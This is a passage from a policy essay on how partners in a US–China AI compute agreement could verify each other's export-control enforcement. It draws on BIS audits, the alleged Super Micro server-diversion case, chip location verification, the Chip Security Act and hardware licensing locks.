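The auditors exposed weak enforcement in Washington. BIS listed 642 checks on goods in China and Hong Kong for the 2020 to 2024 fiscal years. Of these, 99 were still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS's managers didn't know until the auditors told them. The database couldn't send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check by hand. This looks much more like bad administration than shirking, and BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations. Anyone in Beijing can read the report, though some details are blacked out. Each partner in an agreement should have independent auditors like these and publish their findings, because the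 auditors can open files that a foreign inspector would never see.

An AI pact would need much shorter deadlines. BIS's two deadlines add up to about four months, while the firm imagined at the start would need only about a week for its forbidden training run. The penalty should also start automatically. BIS "may" list a company but doesn't have to, so a government could hold off before a summit. Both partners would also need something to withhold. The United States can threaten to stop selling chips, but China would need its own threat against American companies it couldn't inspect, such as cutting off their access to Chinese components or customers.

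### When inspectors see fake servers

Inspectors who gain access to a site may still not see the real goods. The best example is the Super Micro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, alleges that co-founder Wally Liaw and the Taiwan manager, Steven Chang, had a South-East Asian company buy $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be their final user. Meanwhile, a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

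Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to the indictment as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. In August 2025 the company recorded a count of 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China.

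Some of the same replicas were allegedly ready for the US Commerce Department's inspectors that December. On 18 December, the day before their visit, cameras allegedly recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and sticking them on the replicas. Prosecutors say Sun pretended to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm when he answered the inspectors' questions.

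Sun has admitted only part of this account. He pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, covering conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and says it requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. The reports still attribute the replicas and the false statements to the indictment, so it is safest to treat those details as allegations.

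Sun's plea doesn't settle the case against anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. The company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and controls in a statement quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*.

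If the allegations are true, smugglers went to great lengths to deceive inspectors who had done their job. A failed inspection is therefore weak evidence of shirking. To use invented numbers, if elaborate replicas fool a diligent inspectorate 30% of the time and a shirking one 60% of the time, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of shirking only to 67% after one failure. The real gap between the two rates could easily be smaller, since a convincing replica may fool almost anybody who only reads labels.

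What officials do afterwards is better evidence. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months after the December visit, which makes it unlikely that American officials were deliberately ignoring the trade. They were slower to stop the trade itself, since the largest shipments that the indictment traces to China left in April and May 2025. The country that housed the warehouse should also be judged by what its officials did afterwards. They may not have known about the replicas in December, but they could hardly claim ignorance once the indictment was filed in March.

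Inspectors could also make replicas much harder to use by picking servers at random, switching them on and running a short program that only the declared chip can complete at full speed. If every server were a replica, the first test would expose them. If only a tenth of the 2,107 servers were replicas, inspectors who tested 30 at random would find at least one about 96% of the time. The buyer would have to provide a test bench with power and cooling for boxed servers. Chips that report their own location might reduce the number of visits, though smugglers would try to fake those reports too.

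The case should also make a partner cautious about good inspection results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covered 676 end-use checks on possible diversion to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified because the officer couldn't complete the check. The 80% that passed may have been honest buyers, but nobody knows how many had prepared for the visit. Specialists also chose sites haphazardly. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, another went back as far as five years, and most of those interviewed didn't know or use the main targeting guidelines. An agreement that counted only completed visits would give a partner full credit even if it inspected the wrong buyers.

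### Investigating together, with deadlines

A partner's own officers decide which leads to follow after a suspicious visit, and the other partner usually doesn't learn which ones they ignored. Joint investigations would let the other partner see some of those decisions. American agencies already investigate jointly at home. Axelrod described teams in 14 locations that put BIS agents, the FBI, homeland security investigators and a federal prosecutor on the same technology cases. Export Compliance Daily reported that by January 2024 BIS was also organising a network with Japan and South Korea for "joint investigative approaches".

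China would not get the same access as Japan and South Korea, which are American allies. A joint team with China would have to be limited to one named case at a time. Each partner could send two or three officers to watch containers being opened, sit in on interviews and read the evidence on the suspect, but not the files on informants or other cases. If the local officers found a phone number for the organiser and never called it, the visiting officers would at least know. But the visiting officers might be spies, or might warn a suspect whom their own government wanted to protect.

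Case referrals need less trust, and deadlines would make them easy to count, but the deadlines have to apply to the early steps. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS had closed only seven of 290 Russia and Belarus cases, but also that an investigation generally takes four to five years. A deadline for convictions would therefore show nothing until long after a forbidden AI project had finished. The first three steps of the illustrative timetable below would fit within the week that the imagined firm needs.

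| Step after a referral | Deadline | What the partners would count |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge it and give it a file number | 24 hours | Share acknowledged on time |
| Hold the shipment or freeze the cloud account | 48 hours | Shipments and accounts actually stopped |
| Visit the site with an officer from the other partner | 5 days | Visits made and servers switched on |
| Report the findings and the remaining leads | 30 days | Leads followed, and reasons for dropping the others |
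| Explain any decision not to prosecute | 14 days after the decision | Explanations given, by type of suspect |

A deadline helps only if somebody notices when an officer misses it. BIS specialists had ten days to send a favourable check to their supervisor and five days to send an unsatisfactory one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 76 checks in China and Hong Kong that had stayed open beyond those limits, half of them for more than a year. Because of the delays, BIS did not open preliminary investigations in five cases or put the Chinese parties on its watch list in 13. A pact should therefore keep referrals in a register that both partners can see, with automatic reminders and an automatic consequence for lateness. For instance, if a partner hadn't frozen a suspect's account after 48 hours, chip deliveries to the cloud provider could stop until the partner froze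 it.

Each partner could then measure the other's effort on known cases. If one freezes 36 of 40 suspect accounts on time and the other freezes nine, both can see the difference without secret files. Poor referrals might explain the lower number, so each referral should contain a minimum amount of evidence, such as serial numbers, an address or payment records. A yearly limit on referrals would stop either partner from flooding the other with weak cases to make it miss its deadlines.

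A partner determined to avoid enforcement could still meet the timetable with token visits and copied explanations. To discourage this, a joint team could reopen one in ten closed cases, chosen at random, and follow the leads again. If the team quickly found the organiser in several cases where local officers had reported no trace, the partner's punctual replies would be very weak evidence of real enforcement.

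Referrals also cover only violations that somebody has already found, so the partners would need random container checks and planted tests to measure how well each one searches. If they couldn't agree to tests, they could at least count the referrals each sent the other. A partner with busy ports that received 40 referrals in a year and sent none would probably not be searching very hard.

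## Can chips that report their location reveal a partner's failures?

Location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near its declared place, could reveal some unreported violations, because a chip moved to a forbidden project would stop replying from where its owner said it was. It might also defeat fake servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme, because a replica with a real serial-number label still can't do the cryptography that the check requires.

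### How reply time limits distance

GPS is a poor way to locate chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and that an owner could feed a chip false ones. The leading proposals instead time messages between the chip and "landmark" servers in known places.

A landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the signature back. When the signature arrives, the landmark stops the clock and uses the matching public key to confirm that this chip made it. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare replies in advance. As long as the key stays inside the chip, a computer in Singapore can't answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

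A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre, and no signal can travel faster than about 300 km per ms. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of *t* ms means the chip is at most 100*t* km away by fibre, or 150*t* km at the physical limit. The table applies this to a landmark in Singapore, about 2,600 km from Shenzhen.

| Round trip | Farthest by fibre | Farthest physically possible | Places the reply rules out |
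|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and all of mainland China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | All of mainland China, including the island of Hainan |
| 17 ms | 1,700 km | 2,550 km | Shenzhen, but not Hainan |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | None of these |

Verifiers should calculate distance using the speed of light, because a smuggler might use a radio link, which carries signals at nearly that speed. Bent cables, routers and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. A chip in Singapore might appear to be up to 800 km from the landmark, but one in Shenzhen can't appear to be within 1,500 km of it unless somebody has copied the chip's key or tampered with the landmark.

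A 10-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. That uncertainty matters little for today's export controls, which aim to keep chips out of China, but under a pact the forbidden project could be in the next town. Distinguishing between two buildings a kilometre apart would require timing accurate to a few millionths of a second. The time a chip takes to sign its reply would probably vary by more than that, so somebody would still have to visit the site.

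### When a reply is late or missing

A late reply proves almost nothing about where a chip is. If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to answer the Singapore landmark, it could be in Shenzhen or next door behind a busy router. The landmark can repeat the request and keep the fastest result. If one attempt in five gets through without much delay, 20 attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one fast reply, provided the delays are independent. A chip that replies slowly every time for a week is therefore worth investigating.

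Missing replies are harder to interpret. The easiest way for a smuggler to hide a chip is to keep it off the internet, but honest owners also switch chips off, break them and move them. Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 100 of them, which never reply. If 3% of the other 9,900 also fail to reply in a given week, 297 of the 397 missing chips belong to honest owners, so a missing chip has only a 25% chance of being a smuggled one. If only 0.5% of the honest owners' chips are still missing after a month, the chance rises to 67%. These rates are invented, but they show why a monitor should treat one missed reply as routine and a month of missed replies as grounds for a visit.

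The biggest gap comes before a chip first goes online. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, notes that reply times reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers typically divert chips at that stage, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. American officials have reportedly hidden tracking devices in some server shipments (SiliconANGLE, *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments*, 2025), but they can hardly do so in every shipment.

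A deadline for the first reply would narrow the gap. If every exported chip had to answer a landmark near its destination within, say, 30 days, the South-East Asian buyer in the Super Micro case would have had to explain why more than 2,000 servers never came online. It could have claimed to be waiting for electricity, but inspectors could then have asked to plug in a few of the servers.

### What already exists

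Location checks need little new hardware. Advanced chips already have the signing feature, and researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year. The network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, compared with BIS's enforcement budget of roughly $55 million.

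CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It still finds that timed checks, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, are the best option available, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and having owners post chips in for examination.

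Avellar reaches a similar conclusion and suggests using the methods in layers. Timed checks would cover every chip cheaply, and an anomaly would trigger a video call or a visit. A video call is less reliable than a visit, since a cheat could stage the scene or generate it with AI. Avellar selected methods that governments could introduce within about a year, and expects that using them for export controls could prepare them for international AI agreements.

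Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to adopt Fleet Intelligence. The software can also track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

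This would reach some of the companies most likely to serve a hidden customer. But the contract would bind only the companies that sign it, and a smuggler who buys the chips second-hand has no reason to install the software.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips abroad. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a July 2026 news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include the act and two other chip bills. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed all three on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the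 sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not as of 5 December.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is less strict than the term "location tracking" suggests. The blogger Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits count as a security mechanism, so the Commerce Department could require only those and never timed checks. The text doesn't require the audits to be unannounced. The department would have a year to bring in the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger ones might take about four years.

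Two other provisions matter more for a pact. Within a year, the department would have to issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after reasonable time for repairs. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. She is right about its value, since nobody can notice a missing chip without a list of which chips should reply from where.

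The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this rests on his recollection, though the H100 demonstration supports him on the basic method. It is more reasonable to doubt that the method would work for millions of chips in thousands of buildings. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that it wouldn't, because chips sit inside devices inside servers, often in opaque arrangements, and their location means little without that context. A signature answers part of this objection because it identifies the chip whatever box it is in, but it doesn't show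 who is using the chip.

Nvidia also objects to "backdoors" and "kill switches", features that would let an outsider enter or disable a chip. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or confine a chip to a set area. It points to the audit option for data centres with no internet connection. The Heritage Foundation adds in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that companies could choose the method that suits them, though Rehman reads the March text as leaving that choice to the Commerce Department.

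The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports to the US government, even one that reports little, and buy from Huawei instead. Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and scale in 2025, so few buyers could have switched without losing performance. If that gap narrows, tracking could push the most suspicious customers towards untracked chips.

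### From a missing chip to a partner's effort

The American system is meant to catch chips on their way to China, which is not a partner in stopping that trade. In a pact, both governments would use the same data to look for chips that had left their declared sites for a forbidden project in any country, and each would watch how the other responded.

The first benefit is a direct measure of leakage. At 100 chips a shipment, the diligent customs service from earlier lost 200 chips and the shirking one lost 1,700. If 50,000 registered chips passed through each service's ports that year, and 0.5% of those that weren't smuggled permanently stopped replying, monitors would find about 450 chips missing for the diligent service and 1,940 for the shirking one. That gap would be obvious, but monitors would still have to compare losses with seizures before judging either service's effort, because demand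 for smuggled chips affects both figures.

Alerts are probably even more useful than totals, because each one has a date. If 64 chips leased out by a Chinese cloud company stopped replying on 2 March, and the pact sent the alert to both governments at the same moment, China couldn't say that it never heard, and the United States could measure how long China took to respond. A shirking partner would also find it harder to respond with only paperwork, because the alert would stay open until the chips signed a new challenge in front of officers from both sides or somebody produced the broken hardware.

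Alerts would also allow safer tests than planted smuggling runs. With the owners' consent, the office that operates the landmarks could take a few legitimate chips offline at random and see how quickly each partner investigated. Neither government would know which alerts were tests, and no forbidden goods would move.

Alerts may come too late to stop a project, even if they could still help in judging a partner. If monitors waited three days before raising an alert and the partner took five more to visit, the firm imagined at the start would already have finished its training run. Shorter waits would catch more runs in time but cause many more false alarms.

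Location checks would miss several kinds of failure. The Shanghai start-up that legally rents about 2,300 chips in Jakarta would pass every check, because the chips are where the operator says they are. A forbidden project that rented computing the same way would pass too. The data also do not show whether police questioned the exporter, a prosecutor brought charges or the organisers have started another company. Avellar likewise notes that, in export controls, these tools detect violations but somebody then has to investigate and punish them.

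Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. A government that has lost interest can leave the alerts from location checks unread. If the partners in a pact shared the data, the other partner would see the alerts accumulating, which is the main reason to share it.

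### Data that both governments can believe

Sharing will work only if neither partner can alter the results. The chip's signature is hard to forge, but the landmark measures how long the chip takes to reply, and whoever runs the landmark could record a slow reply as a fast one to hide a leak, or discard good replies to embarrass the other side. CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, but China would not accept an operator that only the Americans had certified.

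One solution is for each partner to place its own landmark in the same building, and for both to accept a chip's location only when both landmarks record a fast reply. Either partner could then cause a false alarm, but neither could hide a missing chip. Frequent disagreement between the two landmarks would be a reason to inspect them, since they are in the same place.

Another difficulty is that Nvidia, an American company, installs the keys. A Chinese official might worry that the US government could order Nvidia to hand over copies, which would let a computer in Singapore impersonate a chip that had gone elsewhere. Factories could generate each key inside the chip, so that no copy existed, and give both governments the list of public keys before the chips were sold. Chinese experts would still have to examine the firmware. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's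 chips, and in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A complete feed would also reveal where each side's computing is, including military sites. The partners could limit the feed to chips in third countries, where most of the joint policing would take place, and rely on inspections at home. That would miss chips that vanished before export, so each partner would at least have to report when a chip left its territory and where it was going.

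### Chips that would never reply

A location system can flag a chip as missing only if it already has a record of that chip. In Epoch AI's count, many frontier chips had no known owner, and monitors can't ask an unknown owner to install a firmware update. The American bill would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad that never officially changes hands would apparently not be covered.

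Smuggled chips already in China are the largest known group. If China joined a pact, it could order the owners to register them, and the number registered would be some evidence of its effort. But Epoch AI's estimate of the total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so 400,000 registered could be nearly all of them or only a quarter.

The gap left by Chinese-made chips is more serious because it would grow. The public demonstrations used Nvidia hardware, and American export rules can't make Huawei build the same check into the chips it designs and sells. Huawei's supply is significant. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says the company allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Chinese chipmakers were also reportedly trying to triple their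 output of AI chips in 2026.

If the system tracks only American chips, reported leakage could fall even as more chips reach forbidden projects. Before tracking, those projects might get 1,700 Nvidia chips in a year. Afterwards, they might get 300 Nvidia chips and 2,000 untracked Chinese ones. The monitors would report an 82% fall in leakage, although the total had risen from 1,700 to 2,300. Even if each Chinese chip did only half the work of an Nvidia one, the projects would have lost less than a quarter of their computing power.

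Location reporting would also expose American failures more than Chinese ones. A chip smuggled out of an American warehouse would trigger a dated alert in Beijing, while a Huawei chip sold to the same project would trigger no alert in Washington. Before sharing data on its own chips, the United States would have good reason to insist that China require signing keys in all new Chinese AI chips. Until those chips were in use, inspectors would have to count Huawei's output at the factory and track the serial numbers by hand.

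## Could chips that need both partners' permission make enforcement effort matter less?

A missing-chip alert gives both governments a reason to search, but the chip keeps working until someone finds it. A stronger safeguard is a chip that stops working unless someone regularly renews its permission to run. A smuggled chip would then be useless even if customs officers had let it through, so the other partner would have less reason to care how hard those officers had searched.

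Aarne, Fist and Withers made an early case for such chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security. They proposed a security module on every data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. They expected governments to use the module first for export controls and later for international agreements.

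### How a licensed chip would work

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the circuits in detail. Combined with the secure identity that location checks also need, his design would work like this:

1. At the factory, engineers give the chip a private key of its own, which identifies it. They also wire in the public key of the licensing authority.
2. When the chip needs permission to run, it generates a random number, signs it and sends it to the authority.
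3. The authority looks the chip up in a register. If nothing is wrong, it signs a licence that covers that random number and a fixed amount of work.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the permitted work to a counter.
5. Every operation lowers the counter. At zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip's identity lets the authority refuse a particular chip, such as one its owner has reported stolen.

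The licence has to run out by itself because nobody can reliably send a "stop" signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. A data centre can still renew without going online. The chip can check a licence offline, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, so a courier could bring a new one on a storage device.

Petrie proposes putting thousands of separate locks in each chip. Each lock would control a small but essential function, so a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. He calculates that 10,000 locks would occupy about 0.5% of the area of an H100. His earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a quicker but weaker approach, ideally a firmware update that could reach already-sold chips within a year.

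An expired licence could also slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme that cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. The firm's 1,600 chips in the opening example would then do the work of 16, which is the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. They would need two years instead of a week to reach the ban's threshold. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also recommends slowing chips rather than shutting them down, because a complete shutdown would interrupt harmless work on the same system.

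Designers could instead build the slow connections between groups of chips, discussed earlier, into the hardware. One proposal would keep connections outside a fixed group below one gigabyte a second. With groups of 16, the firm would own 100 small clusters instead of one large one. The chips wouldn't need renewed permission, so no government could switch them off later. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such chips as speculative and doubts that the limit would hold for long. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

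### One key or two

Whoever holds the key that signs licences decides which chips run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, therefore treats the key holder as the real governing authority. If the United States held the only key, it could disable smuggled chips without China's help. It could also disable Chinese data centres that used the same chips, or quietly license a forbidden project in a friendly country.

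*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for AI chips that several governments could control, among other uses. The design seals the chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, smaller processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could count training compute, check licences or enforce rules that several governments had signed.

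If Washington and Beijing each held a key, they would have to decide whether a chip needs one signature or both. That choice would determine what each could do without the other's knowledge.

| Signature the chip needs | Who could secretly license a forbidden project | Who could switch off the other's chips |
|---|---|---|
| American | The United States | The United States |
| American or Chinese | Either partner | Neither partner alone |
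| American and Chinese | Neither partner alone | Either partner |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. This is meant to prevent abuse, since all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. It would reassure a government worried about its own data centres, but it would also let a partner that shirks enforcement keep a client's smuggled chips running. Requiring licences from both partners would prevent this, but each could then stop the other's chips by withholding its licence, so no arrangement with only two licensing states avoids both dangers.

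### How long it would take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, found no prototype of a chip that needs several parties' approval. It also lists unsettled basic questions, such as what should happen when one signatory doesn't answer. It describes hardware off-switches as closer to reality, but they also lack working prototypes.

Some of the parts needed for such chips exist. Nvidia's H100 has identity keys fused in at the factory and checks its firmware's signature at startup. Intel has a commercial product that unlocks processor features with a licence. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype that tests an AI model on existing hardware without revealing either the model or the test, though the prototype doesn't control whether the chip runs.

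In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues used the same study's estimate of two to five years for chips that must resist secret cheating by capable states. They counted from late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since the study came out. They added that less secure versions might be ready within months.

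The chips would then have to reach data centres. The CNAS study allowed about four years for new chips to spread, while Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit old ones in one to two years if governments were already tracking them. If development and installation didn't overlap, retrofitted chips would be in place between late 2028 and late 2032, and new ones between late 2031 and late 2034.

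These dates are very rough. Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their estimates for such mechanisms, and they assume strong political will. AI tools may speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and owners would have to install them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the opportunity may pass in the meantime, because the plan depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips.

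### If the smuggled chip has the lock

Suppose the firm's 1,600 chips need signatures from both governments to run. In Petrie's 2025 design, the counter that tracks a chip's remaining permission resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chips would arrive at the warehouse with no permission left. The firm would then need new licences from both governments, which had each promised to stop it.

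The firmware version is less strict because it lets a chip store unused licences in permanent memory, so a smuggled chip could arrive with some. The firm needs about 175 hours of work from each chip to reach the banned level. Licences for 48 hours per chip would get it 27% of the way, while a month's worth would let it finish the run with three weeks to spare.

Locks would make a partner's customs work matter much less. In the earlier example, the diligent customs service let 200 chips through and the shirking one let through 1,700. If locks disabled 95% of smuggled chips, only 10 would still work in the first case and 85 in the second. The difference between good and bad enforcement would fall from 1,500 working chips to 75. The 95% figure is invented. The gap might shrink further, since smugglers would presumably attempt fewer shipments if most of their chips were useless on arrival.

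Some enforcement would still matter. A front company could keep requesting licences for chips it had already sent elsewhere, so the authority would need to check their location before each renewal. A location check can't show who is renting the chips, so each partner would still have to make its cloud companies identify their customers, and the other partner would still have to judge how hard it was trying to do so.

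The lock would also weaken the common excuse that chips were lost, which a government could use to hide chips it had diverted to a secret project of its own. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and suggest denying licences to every chip reported missing. An honest partner would lose nothing, because it no longer has the chips. This works only if the chips need both partners' signatures, because otherwise the partner that hid them could license them itself.

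### If the chip never had the lock

A buyer who can't use a locked chip will look for an unlocked one. Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism could prevent a country with its own chip industry from leaving the lock out of its chips. If Huawei's chips had no lock, smugglers would switch to them, and the United States would again have to judge how well Chinese officials searched containers and followed up on case referrals.

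Older chips pose the same problem in every country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that they would stay in use for a long time, although their share of the world's computing would fall as owners bought locked ones. The falling share would do little to solve the problem, because the roughly 20 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would still exist, and the firm needs only one in every 12,600 of them.

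Aarne and Petrie propose a census of older chips, and then a recall and retrofit for some of them. Each government would have to run the census on its own territory, so its effort would matter as much as before. Its effort against smugglers might matter more, because unlocked chips would become scarcer and more valuable.

The partners could at least ban the production of unlocked chips, and inspectors could check much of their compliance at the few factories that can make advanced chips. Controlling the chips already in use would still depend on customs officers, police and prosecutors.

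### If a partner licenses a client's chips

Suppose the United States secretly wants a forbidden project in an allied country to continue. If chips need only an American signature to run, the United States can license the project's smuggled chips while its customs officers seize every new shipment they find. If China checked only the seizures, it would see excellent enforcement and miss the licenses.

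China would need proof that the United States had not issued certain licences. Petrie and colleagues point out that this is much harder than proving that it had, since anyone who holds a licence can show it. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the key each government uses to sign updates to a chip's rules inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs. The partners could do the same with licences. If the United States handed over numbers 1 to 5,000 and 5,002 to 9,000, China would ask about 5,001. Licences signed with a second copy of the key would leave no such gap, so Chinese observers would have to watch the Americans create the key to check that no one copied it.

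If the chips needed both signatures, American officials would have to deceive China or get around the lock. They might list the ally's chips as part of a data centre in Ohio so that China would sign for them, steal the Chinese key, or have a factory produce chips with a faulty lock. China would need to know whether its key was safe and whether the factories were honest.

Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras and staff from each major bloc in the factories, random allocation of finished devices to customers, and detailed testing of about one device in 1,000. At that rate, if 1,600 chips had been doctored, testers would have about an 80% chance of picking at least one of them, but if only 100 had been, the chance would be about 10%. The testers would also have to recognise the flaw, which a skilled designer would try to make look like an ordinary mistake.

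If neither side trusted the other's engineers, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise security costs from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. They note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Chinese experts would have similar worries about an American lock.

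Watching a few keys and factories should be easier than judging thousands of customs officers. But a mistake would be far more serious than a careless officer letting one container through, because a stolen key could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

### The dispute over the H20

China has already objected to the possibility of much less intrusive controls. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

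The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. According to TRT World, the regulator also cited American AI experts as revealing that Nvidia's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

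Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control" them. A few days later, the company's David Reber argued against kill switches in general, saying that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Sun 2025). He warned that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure for hostile actors to attack.

Nvidia's denial fits the engineering literature better than the claim that shutdown technology is mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of a hardware off-switch even in 2026. The suspicion still had some basis, because CNAS had written 18 months earlier that chips from Nvidia and other leading firms already had many of the features such controls would need.

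Reber's objection applies only partly to licences. The lock would be public, and Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so it would not be a secret backdoor. Their thousands of locks also avoid a single point of failure inside the chip, though the signing key would still be one outside it. And if Washington refused to renew a licence, the effect on a data centre in Shanghai would be the same as that of a shutdown signal.

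The argument continued in 2026, when Beijing protested against the American chip bills. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that even this bill would not lead to compulsory licences. If China objects to tracking alone, it is unlikely to accept an American licensing key.

China would have a stronger reason to accept a system in which it held a key too, but domestic chips are a growing alternative. In August 2025 the brokerage firm Bernstein forecast that China would meet 55% of its own demand for AI chips by 2027, up from 17%.

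### If a partner withholds its signature

If every chip needed both signatures, either government could stop the other's AI computing by not signing. Suppose licences last three days and one government stops signing during a trade dispute. By the fourth day, hospitals and banks that rely on the other's chips would be losing services. The threat would be greater for the partner with more AI computing, because it would have more to lose.

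Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous version, in which one government has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. That government could then refuse to sign for anyone else, which would leave it with the only large data centres still running.

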